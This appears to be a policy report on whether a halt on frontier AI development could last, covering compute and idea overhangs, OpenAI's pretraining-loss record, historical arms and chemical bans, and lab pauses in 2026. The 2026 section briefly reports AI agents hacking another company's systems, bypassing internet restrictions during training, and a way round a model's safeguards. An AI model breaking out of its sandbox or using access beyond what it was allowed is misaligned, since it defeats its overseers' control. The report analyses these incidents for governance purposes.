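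The models cannot predict when a halt would end. Plausible changes to the inputs move Gan's limit anywhere from the first days of the pause to nearly three years in, and Gan describes the dates as conditional on those inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. Even where cooperation can be sustained, racing is also a stable outcome, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too.

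The game also omits several things that would affect a real agreement. It has only two countries and no false alarms. It treats each review of the agreement separately, although the prospect of renewing it many times could make cooperation easier. It includes the money spent on monitoring but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which may be a larger obstacle for some governments.

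Some of the missing numbers could be measured. Governments could have a team try to hide a training run, then record how long inspectors take to find it. This would replace one of Gan's assumed inputs with an observed one.

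## Whether stored-up hardware would cause a jump when a halt ended

In Gan's model, growing compute shortens a pause because it helps anyone who cheats. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 pause debate sets out an argument that growing compute could also make the end of a halt dangerous, even if nobody cheated. A pause might slightly slow the search for better methods, since there would be fewer large models to test them on, but it would not slow the improvement of chips at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use everything that had accumulated, and AI would advance in "one giant jump".

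The objection is to the speed of that advance. If models improve gradually, developers can find and correct faults in each one before they build the next. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, feared that a compute overhang would lead to progress too fast for safety researchers to study. On this view, a pause that ended in a jump could be worse than no pause.

Better chips would also help existing models, which can work on a problem for longer or in more copies when computing is cheap. Ending the halt gradually would soften the jump but not prevent it. To use up the stored chips, developers would still, for a time, have to expand their training runs faster than the chip supply was growing.

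Ideas can accumulate during a halt, just as hardware can. If researchers may still run small experiments, they will find methods that nobody is allowed to use in a larger model. Stopping chip production prevents an overhang of hardware, but only limits on research can reduce an overhang of untested ideas.

### A three-year halt in numbers

A rough calculation shows how large the jump could be. Suppose that before the halt, the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. Suppose also that during the halt, the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with sales, and methods improve 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year, the rate measured at fixed scale.

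After three years there would be 15.6 times as much computing power, and methods would be 4.1 to 6.9 times as efficient. If the largest run grew in step with the stock of chips, its effective compute would be 64 to 107 times that of the last run before the halt. If H is the growth in hardware and M the improvement in methods, the progress released, in months at the old pace, is

12 × ln(H × M) / ln 15

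which comes to between 18 and 21 months.

The table shows the same calculation for other levels of chip production. The middle rows assume that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did for graphics chips between 2006 and 2021. All the cases assume that no chips wear out.

| Chip production during a three-year halt | Growth in chip stock | Progress released by chips alone | Progress released by chips and methods |
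|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 15.6x | 12 months | 18 to 21 months |
| Spending on chips stays level | 5.3x | 7 months | 14 to 16 months |
| Spending halves at the start and stays there | 3.1x | 5 months | 11 to 14 months |
| Production stops | 1x | None | 6 to 9 months |

Even in the first row, AI would end up at least 15 months behind where it would have been without a halt. The overhang cancels around half of the delay. It could cancel more if developers also returned to the old trend in the size of training runs, which had been growing faster than chip sales. Runs would then be 125 times as large as before the halt, which would release 28 to 30 months of progress. But each run would need about eight times its previous share of the world's chips, or much longer to finish.

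The last column applies to a halt that stops developers from using better methods to build more capable models. Under a simple compute cap, developers would use each method as they found it, so capability would rise gradually during the halt and a jump at the end would come mostly from the stored-up chips.

The calculation also treats hardware and methods as independent, although some methods become more valuable as training runs grow. If a method found during the halt gained value with scale as the Transformer did, a 15.6-fold increase in the size of runs would make it about 2.2 times as valuable. That would add three or four months to the jump. But some of the stored methods would fail in the first large run, which would make the jump smaller.

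Besides training a larger model, companies could use the chips to run more AI agents and more experiments. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each contributes, 15.6 times as many of both would make research go about 4.5 times as fast as just before the halt. Without a halt, companies would have had at least as many chips by then, but research would have reached that speed over three years instead of at once.

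### Whether chips would keep accumulating

A pause would slow hardware growth at least somewhat, contrary to the claim that it would not slow it at all. At the historical rate of improvement, three years of better chips would raise computing power per dollar only 2.3-fold. The rest of the 15.6-fold growth comes from buyers spending more each year, partly because they expect each generation of models to be more useful than the last. A halt would remove that expectation and most of the demand for chips to train new models.

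Some demand for chips would remain, because companies would still need them to serve their existing models, and many businesses have yet to adopt those models. Even if spending suddenly halved, computing power would triple in three years, as the table shows.

Developers who expected the halt to end on a known date would have good reason to buy chips shortly beforehand. If they thought it might last for decades, they would have little reason to buy equipment that would be obsolete before they could use it. Falling demand is therefore a better reply to the overhang argument if the halt is indefinite than if it is a three-year pause. Even then, governments could not rely on falling demand instead of limiting chip production, because investors might still expect the halt to end soon.

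### Whether developers could use the chips at once

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that capping training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or is evaded, and if progress can then return most of the way to its old trend. The possible outcomes range from developers catching up to where they would have been without the cap to growth resuming at the old rate, in which case a two-year halt would delay everything by two years. The post puts the actual outcome somewhere between these extremes but doesn't estimate where.

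One of its test questions is whether a leading company could quickly carry out a training run of 10^28 FLOP, and what would stop it. Hardware no longer would. A data centre with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the size of the largest that Epoch AI knows of, could do the run in a little over six months at 40% of its peak speed. The run would be about twenty times the size of the largest known one. There is therefore already some room for larger runs, and a halt on chip production would not remove it.

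Experience is harder to store than hardware. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the same company did one of 10^27 the year before. A company that tried to train at sixteen times its former scale after a three-year break would face several generations of new technical problems at once, and some of its staff would have left. AI agents would make up for part of this, since they already monitor training runs well.

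A halt would also stop new models from contributing to further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and skilled people, producing useful data and helping with research. AI Impacts concludes that losing these contributions makes a full return to the old trend less realistic. They could resume quickly, though, once companies were free to release better models, because a successful first model after the halt would bring in a great deal of money.

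How the halt ended would probably matter more than any of this. Governments could raise a cap in stages. If they let training runs grow fivefold a year, as they did before the halt, developers would need about 1.7 years to use a 15.6-fold increase in chips, and longer if chip production continued. Progress would still be fast, but there would be no jump.

But governments can only plan an ending that they choose. AI Impacts lists several that they might not choose: a law expires and nobody renews it, a court strikes it down, attitudes change, or a rival's success causes alarm. If a treaty broke down over a suspected secret project, every party would also be in a hurry, and none would wait for a schedule.

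According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate and is not the Barnett of MIRI, expected that because of this overhang an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang disastrously or require more and more draconian international pressure to sustain. The overhang could make a halt either more or less durable. As chips accumulate, governments have more reason to fear a sudden end and so to keep the agreement going, but a government that left first could also do more with the chips. A halt on chip production weakens both effects.

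### The search for a precedent

If jumps after a pause were common, other technologies should have had them. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for cases in which progress stopped and then rapidly returned to its old trend, and found none.

That counts against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, but it is weak evidence about AI. A good precedent would need an equivalent of training compute, an input that grew steadily until something outside the field stopped developers from using it. AI Impacts doubts that a great historical analogue exists. Wars and depressions interrupt many technologies, but they usually interrupt the supply of materials, money and labour too, so nothing accumulates. The interwar naval treaties are a plausible precedent because marine engineering kept improving while the treaties limited battleships, but a navy needed years to build a ship, whereas a company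 with idle chips could train a model in months.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The closest recent case comes from within AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published in November, records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. The test text is internal code that OpenAI kept out of training.

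Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the measure, which is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in the test text. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then barely fell, to about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for the reasoning model o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was a partial exception at 0.876. The newest models are below 0.8, and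 OpenAI reports that one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The improvement from GPT-4o to a loss of 0.76 would have taken six and a half years at the first rate, but takes eleven months at the second. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should slow over time, because each further tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before.

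One explanation is that research has become faster, with AI doing more of it. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers another in *gw's Shortform* and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. The company then solved the problem and applied the improvements and the added chips together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for a few overlapping increases in scale.

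gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is true. If it is right, something much like a compute overhang has already happened, by accident and in one company. Pretraining stalled for about two years, chips and ideas accumulated, and much of the lost progress seems to have arrived within a year. That would be evidence for the catch-up end of AI Impacts' range, and against the view that a company can only resume at its old rate.

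The published evidence isn't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, unless AI has since begun to speed up the research as well. If research has become permanently faster, the loss should keep falling steeply. Pachocki leans towards further acceleration and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. It would also help to know how much compute each model took, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A sharp rise in FLOP in early 2026 would point to stored hardware. A small rise would point to better methods, but wouldn't show whether they were new or had been waiting to be used.

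Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could make the slow years look slower than they were, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small.

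A sudden fall in loss also need not mean a jump in what models can do. Two broad indices of capability show no break like the one in the loss, according to a METR note of December 5 reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands before it answers. In Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's progress during the flat years came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training. If so, pretraining may have caught up in 2026 without an equally sudden change in overall capability.

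This makes the case less alarming as a model for the end of a halt, but also less similar to one. OpenAI never stopped releasing better models, earning money from them and hiring, so it kept all the advantages that a halt would interrupt. A halt that also covered post-training would leave more to be released when it ended.

The doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress since late 2025, which METR attributes mostly to AI, may be a second case of delayed progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace doubled similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to explain the speedup. He asks whether Anthropic's acceleration is the same one arriving a year later. On the public index, Anthropic's models improved at a faster rate rather than jumping to a new level, and over the following months Anthropic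 caught up with OpenAI and passed it. If a halt ended like this, progress would run at double speed for a period rather than jump all at once.

### What a limit on loss would store up

OpenAI published the record to support a proposal for pacing AI. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each limit would be a small halt that ended when the milestone was reached, so the question of whether stored-up hardware would cause a jump applies to each one.

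A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it applies to the result of pretraining, however much compute a company uses. Better methods would reduce the compute needed to train the permitted model, and so make it easier to build in secret, but they would not make its predictions better.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists three objections from the reply: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the measured loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently, and a limit would encourage more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path.

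A limit on loss would miss much of the difference in capability between models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have banned GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

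In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result held whether the test text was code or web pages. If it carried over to closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Companies that could improve their models only through post-training might also get more out of it than these developers did.

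The other half of the progress could accumulate if companies spent the halt finding better ways to train, as Kaplan warns in Lorica's account. They could test methods in small runs that stayed within the limit. Small runs predict the loss of a large one well, so a company could know in advance roughly how good its next model would be. If pretraining research continued at full speed, a three-year limit would store up as much as 17 months of progress by Ivanov's central estimate, close to the 18 to 21 months in the hardware example.

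AI Impacts is sceptical that companies kept from larger runs would make much faster progress on methods. People who specialise in scaling up may not be good at inventing algorithms, and if a company could find better methods faster, it would presumably be doing so already. This argument applies better to people than to chips, since AI agents can run experiments on the computing power that larger runs would have used. Kaplan's warning does not depend on research speeding up, because an overhang of ideas would build up even if research continued at the same pace.

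Smaller steps between limits would reduce the jump. At the pace of 2026, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.02 in about seven weeks. Limits 0.02 apart would give companies little to release at each one, provided that governments or the companies could tell when a model had reached a limit. At present they could do so only within a single company, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can compare how steeply two companies' curves are falling, but not the values. The Rupture Brief adds that OpenAI's two essays on the subject name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. Until companies share a test, an evaluator could confirm that one company's loss had stopped falling, but not that its rivals had stopped at the same point.

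## How earlier bans on known technologies held or eroded

Anyone who agreed to stop building more capable AI would worry about whether their rivals had stopped too. Governments had the same worry when they limited other technologies their experts already understood. Seven such bans, on technologies ranging from battleships to refrigerant gases, had very different outcomes. For each, it helps to know what was publicly known, what stayed scarce, how anyone checked compliance, how long the ban held, and what ended or saved it.

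### Limits that governments openly abandoned

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to build almost no new battleships for ten years, to scrap dozens of ships, including some that were half built, and to keep later battleships under 35,000 tons. All five navies knew how to build battleships, but the heavy guns and armour came from a few specialised factories, and a hull took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments reported the dimensions of each new ship to one another and mostly trusted these reports.

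The battleship limits lasted almost fifteen years, helped by a second treaty, signed in London in 1930. Competition shifted to cruisers, smaller warships whose numbers the 1922 treaty had not limited. There was also some cheating. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan withdrew, not because of cheating. Japan resented a ratio that allowed it three tons of battleship for every five of Britain's or America's, and it gave the required two years' notice in December 1934.

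Because the materials were scarce and construction was slow, the other navies still had time. In 1934, while the treaty still bound Japan, its designers began work on Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. The ship did not enter service until December 1941. Foreign navies knew that Japan was building something large, but for years they underestimated the size of the ship and its guns.

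The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 was less formal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they signed nothing and allowed no inspections. Each could detect a large explosion abroad from its radioactive debris and shock waves. All three already had bombs, the scarce material needed to make them and experienced design teams, so the halt restricted only further testing. American scientists at Los Alamos carried on with experiments with nuclear yields of at most a few pounds of TNT, far too small to detect from abroad.

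The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted 34 months. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it tested a bomb within two days. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off, so preparations must have begun well before the announcement. The United States carried out a small underground test two weeks later but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. One reason the Soviet Union gave for resuming was that France, which had never joined the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960.

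The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had far better inspection. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so the deal restricted equipment and materials. Iran cut its installed enrichment centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and sent roughly 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67%. These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the sites with inspectors, cameras and seals, and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

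The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, 28 months after the limits took effect, and restored its sanctions. Inspectors had verified that Iran was complying, but inspection could not keep a new American president in an agreement he thought was bad. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step from July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025.

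Better detection of cheating would probably not have saved any of these three agreements, because in each case a government openly decided to leave. Japan gave two years' notice and the Soviet Union about two days. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover early withdrawal by a single member. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, which is shorter than the notice in roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements that an earlier study examined.

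### Bans on things that are easy to copy or hide

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In practice, companies could sell encryption products abroad only if the products used secret keys of at most 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. The mathematics had been public since the 1970s, and writing the software required no scarce resources.

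Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and people soon copied it to other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, since the controls did not cover print. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

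Faster computers also undermined the 40-bit limit. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one 40-bit key in eight days, and in 1997 a graduate student in California broke another in three and a half hours. The products American companies could legally export were becoming useless, so the companies lobbied harder for change. In 1999 an appeals court found that source code could count as protected speech. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

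Because of the controls, ordinary software sold abroad had weak encryption for most of the decade, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit old export-grade settings on many websites. The controls delayed widespread use of strong encryption but did not stop anyone determined to have it. A halt on AI would need to do better, because a single determined developer might be enough to defeat it.

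The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its weapons programme after signing, even though the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in institutes that claimed to be developing medicines. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, and the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. The microbiology was largely public, the materials were common, and there were no inspections.

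An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe it. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

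The size of the secret Soviet project is a reason to doubt that a project with many participants will leak early. Staff at an American AI company would have more chances to speak out than Soviet scientists did, but a country that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement could impose secrecy similar to the Soviet Union's.

### Bans that lasted

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replaced their failed moratorium with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. They could not agree on a complete ban, partly because an underground test can look like an earthquake from a distance. The American government wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites more often than the Soviet government would allow. Each country could check compliance with the treaty from outside the others' territory, using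 aircraft that collected radioactive dust and, soon afterwards, satellites.

None of the three countries is known to have broken the ban in more than 60 years, apart from some radioactive leaks across borders from underground tests. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Detection was imperfect. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash typical of a nuclear explosion over the southern ocean, and experts still disagree about what caused it.

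The test ban treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and Finke cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke argues that such fears led governments to accept nuclear inspections they would otherwise have considered too costly or intrusive. But the treaty required fairly little of its members. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

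The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required more, because it phased out a whole class of useful products. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists everywhere knew how to make them and the ingredients were not rare, but at first a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's supply. Governments reported what they produced and traded. Every country eventually joined the protocol, which restricted trade with countries outside it and had a fund that paid for factories in poorer countries to switch to other chemicals.

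The Montreal Protocol's most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018, researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. A campaign group then found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

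Scientists combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models and traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China stepped up inspections and enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

Even so, the world took more than five years to notice the problem and discover where much of it came from. The stations happened to be downwind of eastern China, and many other regions had no comparable coverage. The ozone layer recovers over decades, so the delay did limited harm. The same delay would be far too long for an AI treaty if a violator could catch up with the halted leader in a year.

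### Moratoria in biology

Scientists have also stopped biological research voluntarily or because a government stopped funding it. In 1974, leading American biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists knew how to do these experiments but not how dangerous they were. Researchers appear to have complied until scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in early 1975, and formal American guidelines followed in 1976.

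In 2014, the American government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza or two coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause did not cover privately funded or foreign research. The government lifted it in 2017, after writing a new review procedure.

Most scientists and many governments have opposed creating children with heritable genetic edits. But in 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited in China. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The editing tools were cheap and public, and other scientists learned of the births only after they had happened.

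These cases are evidence that short halts can hold among people who share professional standards and expect to resume work under agreed rules. They are weaker evidence about companies or states racing for a large advantage. The embryo case also shows that one person can easily break a norm that nearly everyone else follows.

### The stops on AI in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, and after early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before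 paused any part of development over safety.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published the post, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI also moved most of the computing power freed by its restrictions on Astra to other models.

The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models. An agent had bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from September 20 to October 1.

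Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Outsiders learned of that pause only when Anthropic chose to disclose it. They would have had similar trouble learning that a company had secretly resumed training.

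These stops show that a company can interrupt valuable training at short notice and that staff will accept this for a few weeks. They are very weak evidence about a halt lasting years. The companies themselves chose what to stop and judged when it was safe to resume, and they kept their chips, researchers and plans. A rival could gain only a few weeks, which is too little to test how a company would behave if it were losing its lead.

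The companies do not expect such restraint to last without wider rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly want governments and others to impose limits across the industry. OpenAI said that a company that paused alone could lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

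Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that on June 12 the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. If so, the order removed two products but little of the capability that the government considered dangerous.

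The legal tool was an export control, as it had been for encryption. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use on AI models unprecedented. This time the control took effect at once, because customers used the models through Anthropic's service and had no copies of the weights, whereas PGP's users had copies of the whole program. Closed and open AI models differ in much the same way.

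The suspension lasted less than three weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of approved partners. The remaining controls ended on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models, and that the government could reimpose the restrictions. The case is good evidence that a government can quickly withdraw a model held by one law-abiding company, but it provides almost no evidence about whether rival governments would stop training new ones.

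### What the older cases have in common

The table leaves out the biology moratoria and the short AI stops, which tested compliance much less severely.

| Ban | What was known | What was scarce | How others checked | How long it held | What ended or saved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | How to build battleships | Heavy guns, armour, shipyards | Declarations and naval attachés | Almost 15 years | Japan rejected its quota and left |
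| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Bomb design, in the three countries | Bomb material, test sites | Debris and shock waves | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | How to enrich uranium | Centrifuges, enriched uranium | Inspectors, cameras and seals | 28 months, until the US left | The US restored sanctions and Iran later exceeded the limits |
| US encryption controls, 1990s | The mathematics and much of the software | Almost nothing | Export licences and prosecution | Strong encryption was abroad by 1991 | Copying, foreign products, lobbying and a court case |
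| Biological Weapons Convention, in the Soviet Union | Most of the microbiology | Very little | No inspections | It never did | A defector exposed the programme and Russia admitted it |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Bomb design, in the three countries | Bomb material, test sites | Debris, satellites and shock waves | More than 60 years | Underground testing stayed legal |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | How to make CFCs | Little, though few companies made them at first | Production reports and air samples | Since 1989, with a serious breach in the 2010s | Scientists traced the breach and China acted |

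A common reading of such cases is that scarce materials and visible violations matter more to whether a ban lasts than keeping the technology secret. The table supports the part about secrecy. Both bans that lasted covered things their members already knew how to do, so public knowledge was not enough to make a ban fail.

The evidence that scarcity helps a ban last is much weaker. Four of the bans depended on something scarce, and one of those lasted. One of the three bans that didn't depend on scarcity also lasted. Scarcity mattered more after an agreement had failed. Japan needed years to build a new battleship, and Iran took almost two years to go from its first breach to enriching at 60%, whereas anyone with a copy of PGP could use it immediately. Scarce chips might therefore give other governments more time to respond to a violation of an AI halt without making the violation less likely.

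Bans seem more likely to last when others can see violations, but seven cases are too few to establish this. Serious violations were reasonably visible in five cases, and two of those bans lasted. Neither of the other two bans worked. If the two successes were assigned to the seven cases at random, both would be in the visible group 48% of the time. Visibility had a clearer effect on how bans ended than on whether they ended. When others could see a serious breach, governments usually left the ban openly or, in China's case, corrected the problem, whereas the Soviet biological programme could grow in secret for years.

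How much countries give up by complying may better explain whether a ban lasts. Members of the Partial Test Ban could keep developing bombs underground, and members of the Montreal Protocol could buy other chemicals. Iran lost the economic benefits of its deal when American sanctions returned, and then stopped complying. The naval treaties lasted longest among the failures, and they let navies spend money on other ships. This explanation came after the outcomes were known, so it would need to be tested on cases chosen in advance.

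The sample is also biased in ways that are hard to correct. All seven bans are famous and well documented. The sample omits rules that ended a technology so completely that nobody discusses them, as well as negotiations that never produced a ban. The two nuclear test cases involve the same three governments, which had learned from the first attempt when they made the second. The Partial Test Ban counts as a success if it is judged by what it prohibited, but it failed if the aim was to stop the development of better nuclear weapons.

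A compute cap could likewise last for decades because governments found it easy enough to live with, while better methods kept making AI more capable. Adding a ban on research would give governments and companies much more reason to leave.

### How AI differs

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that nuclear arms control is a good model for setting limits on AI but not for enforcing them. A nuclear warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas the data, algorithms, computing power and people behind AI are spread across the world economy. He points out that China's leading chipmaker produced advanced chips for Huawei within a year of the United States tightening its export controls.

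This view is right about knowledge and published models but too pessimistic about controlling chips. Chip-making is still concentrated, and the largest data centres, like battleships under construction, are hard to hide. But foreign navies could see that Japan was building Yamato without learning how powerful it would be. Inspectors who found a data centre would likewise need access to learn what its chips were doing.

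Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability, whereas a bomb still needs roughly the same amount of uranium or plutonium as it did decades ago. The encryption limit is the closest precedent for this falling compute requirement, since a fixed number of bits offered less protection every year as computers improved. A treaty that only counted chips or FLOP would need much more frequent revision than the test ban did.

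Governments would also give up more by stopping AI than by accepting most of the earlier bans. Finke notes that AI poses a risk of human extinction, which makes it comparable to nuclear and biological weapons, but that countries would also lose economic benefits by restricting it, as they do with environmental rules. CFC users had reasonably cheap substitutes. Existing AI models could provide some of the benefits of better ones, but a country that expected new models to cure diseases or transform its economy might not consider them an adequate substitute.

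The small number of important parties is more encouraging. The Montreal Protocol had to control producers and users in many industries, while only a few companies in two countries are near the frontier of AI. An agreement could therefore begin with about as few governments as the naval treaties did, but keeping it that small would become harder as other countries acquired chips and learned from published models.

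## Whether technical knowledge can be lost

Japan's naval designers could start work on the battleship Yamato while the treaty still bound Japan, because the country's shipyards had never stopped building warships. A halt on AI that lasted several decades might be different. If nobody trained a large model in that time, most of the people who knew how would have retired, and their successors would have to rely on written records.

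Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not write instructions that would teach a child to do it. Tacit knowledge can be lost if nobody passes it on, whereas written knowledge survives as long as someone keeps a copy.

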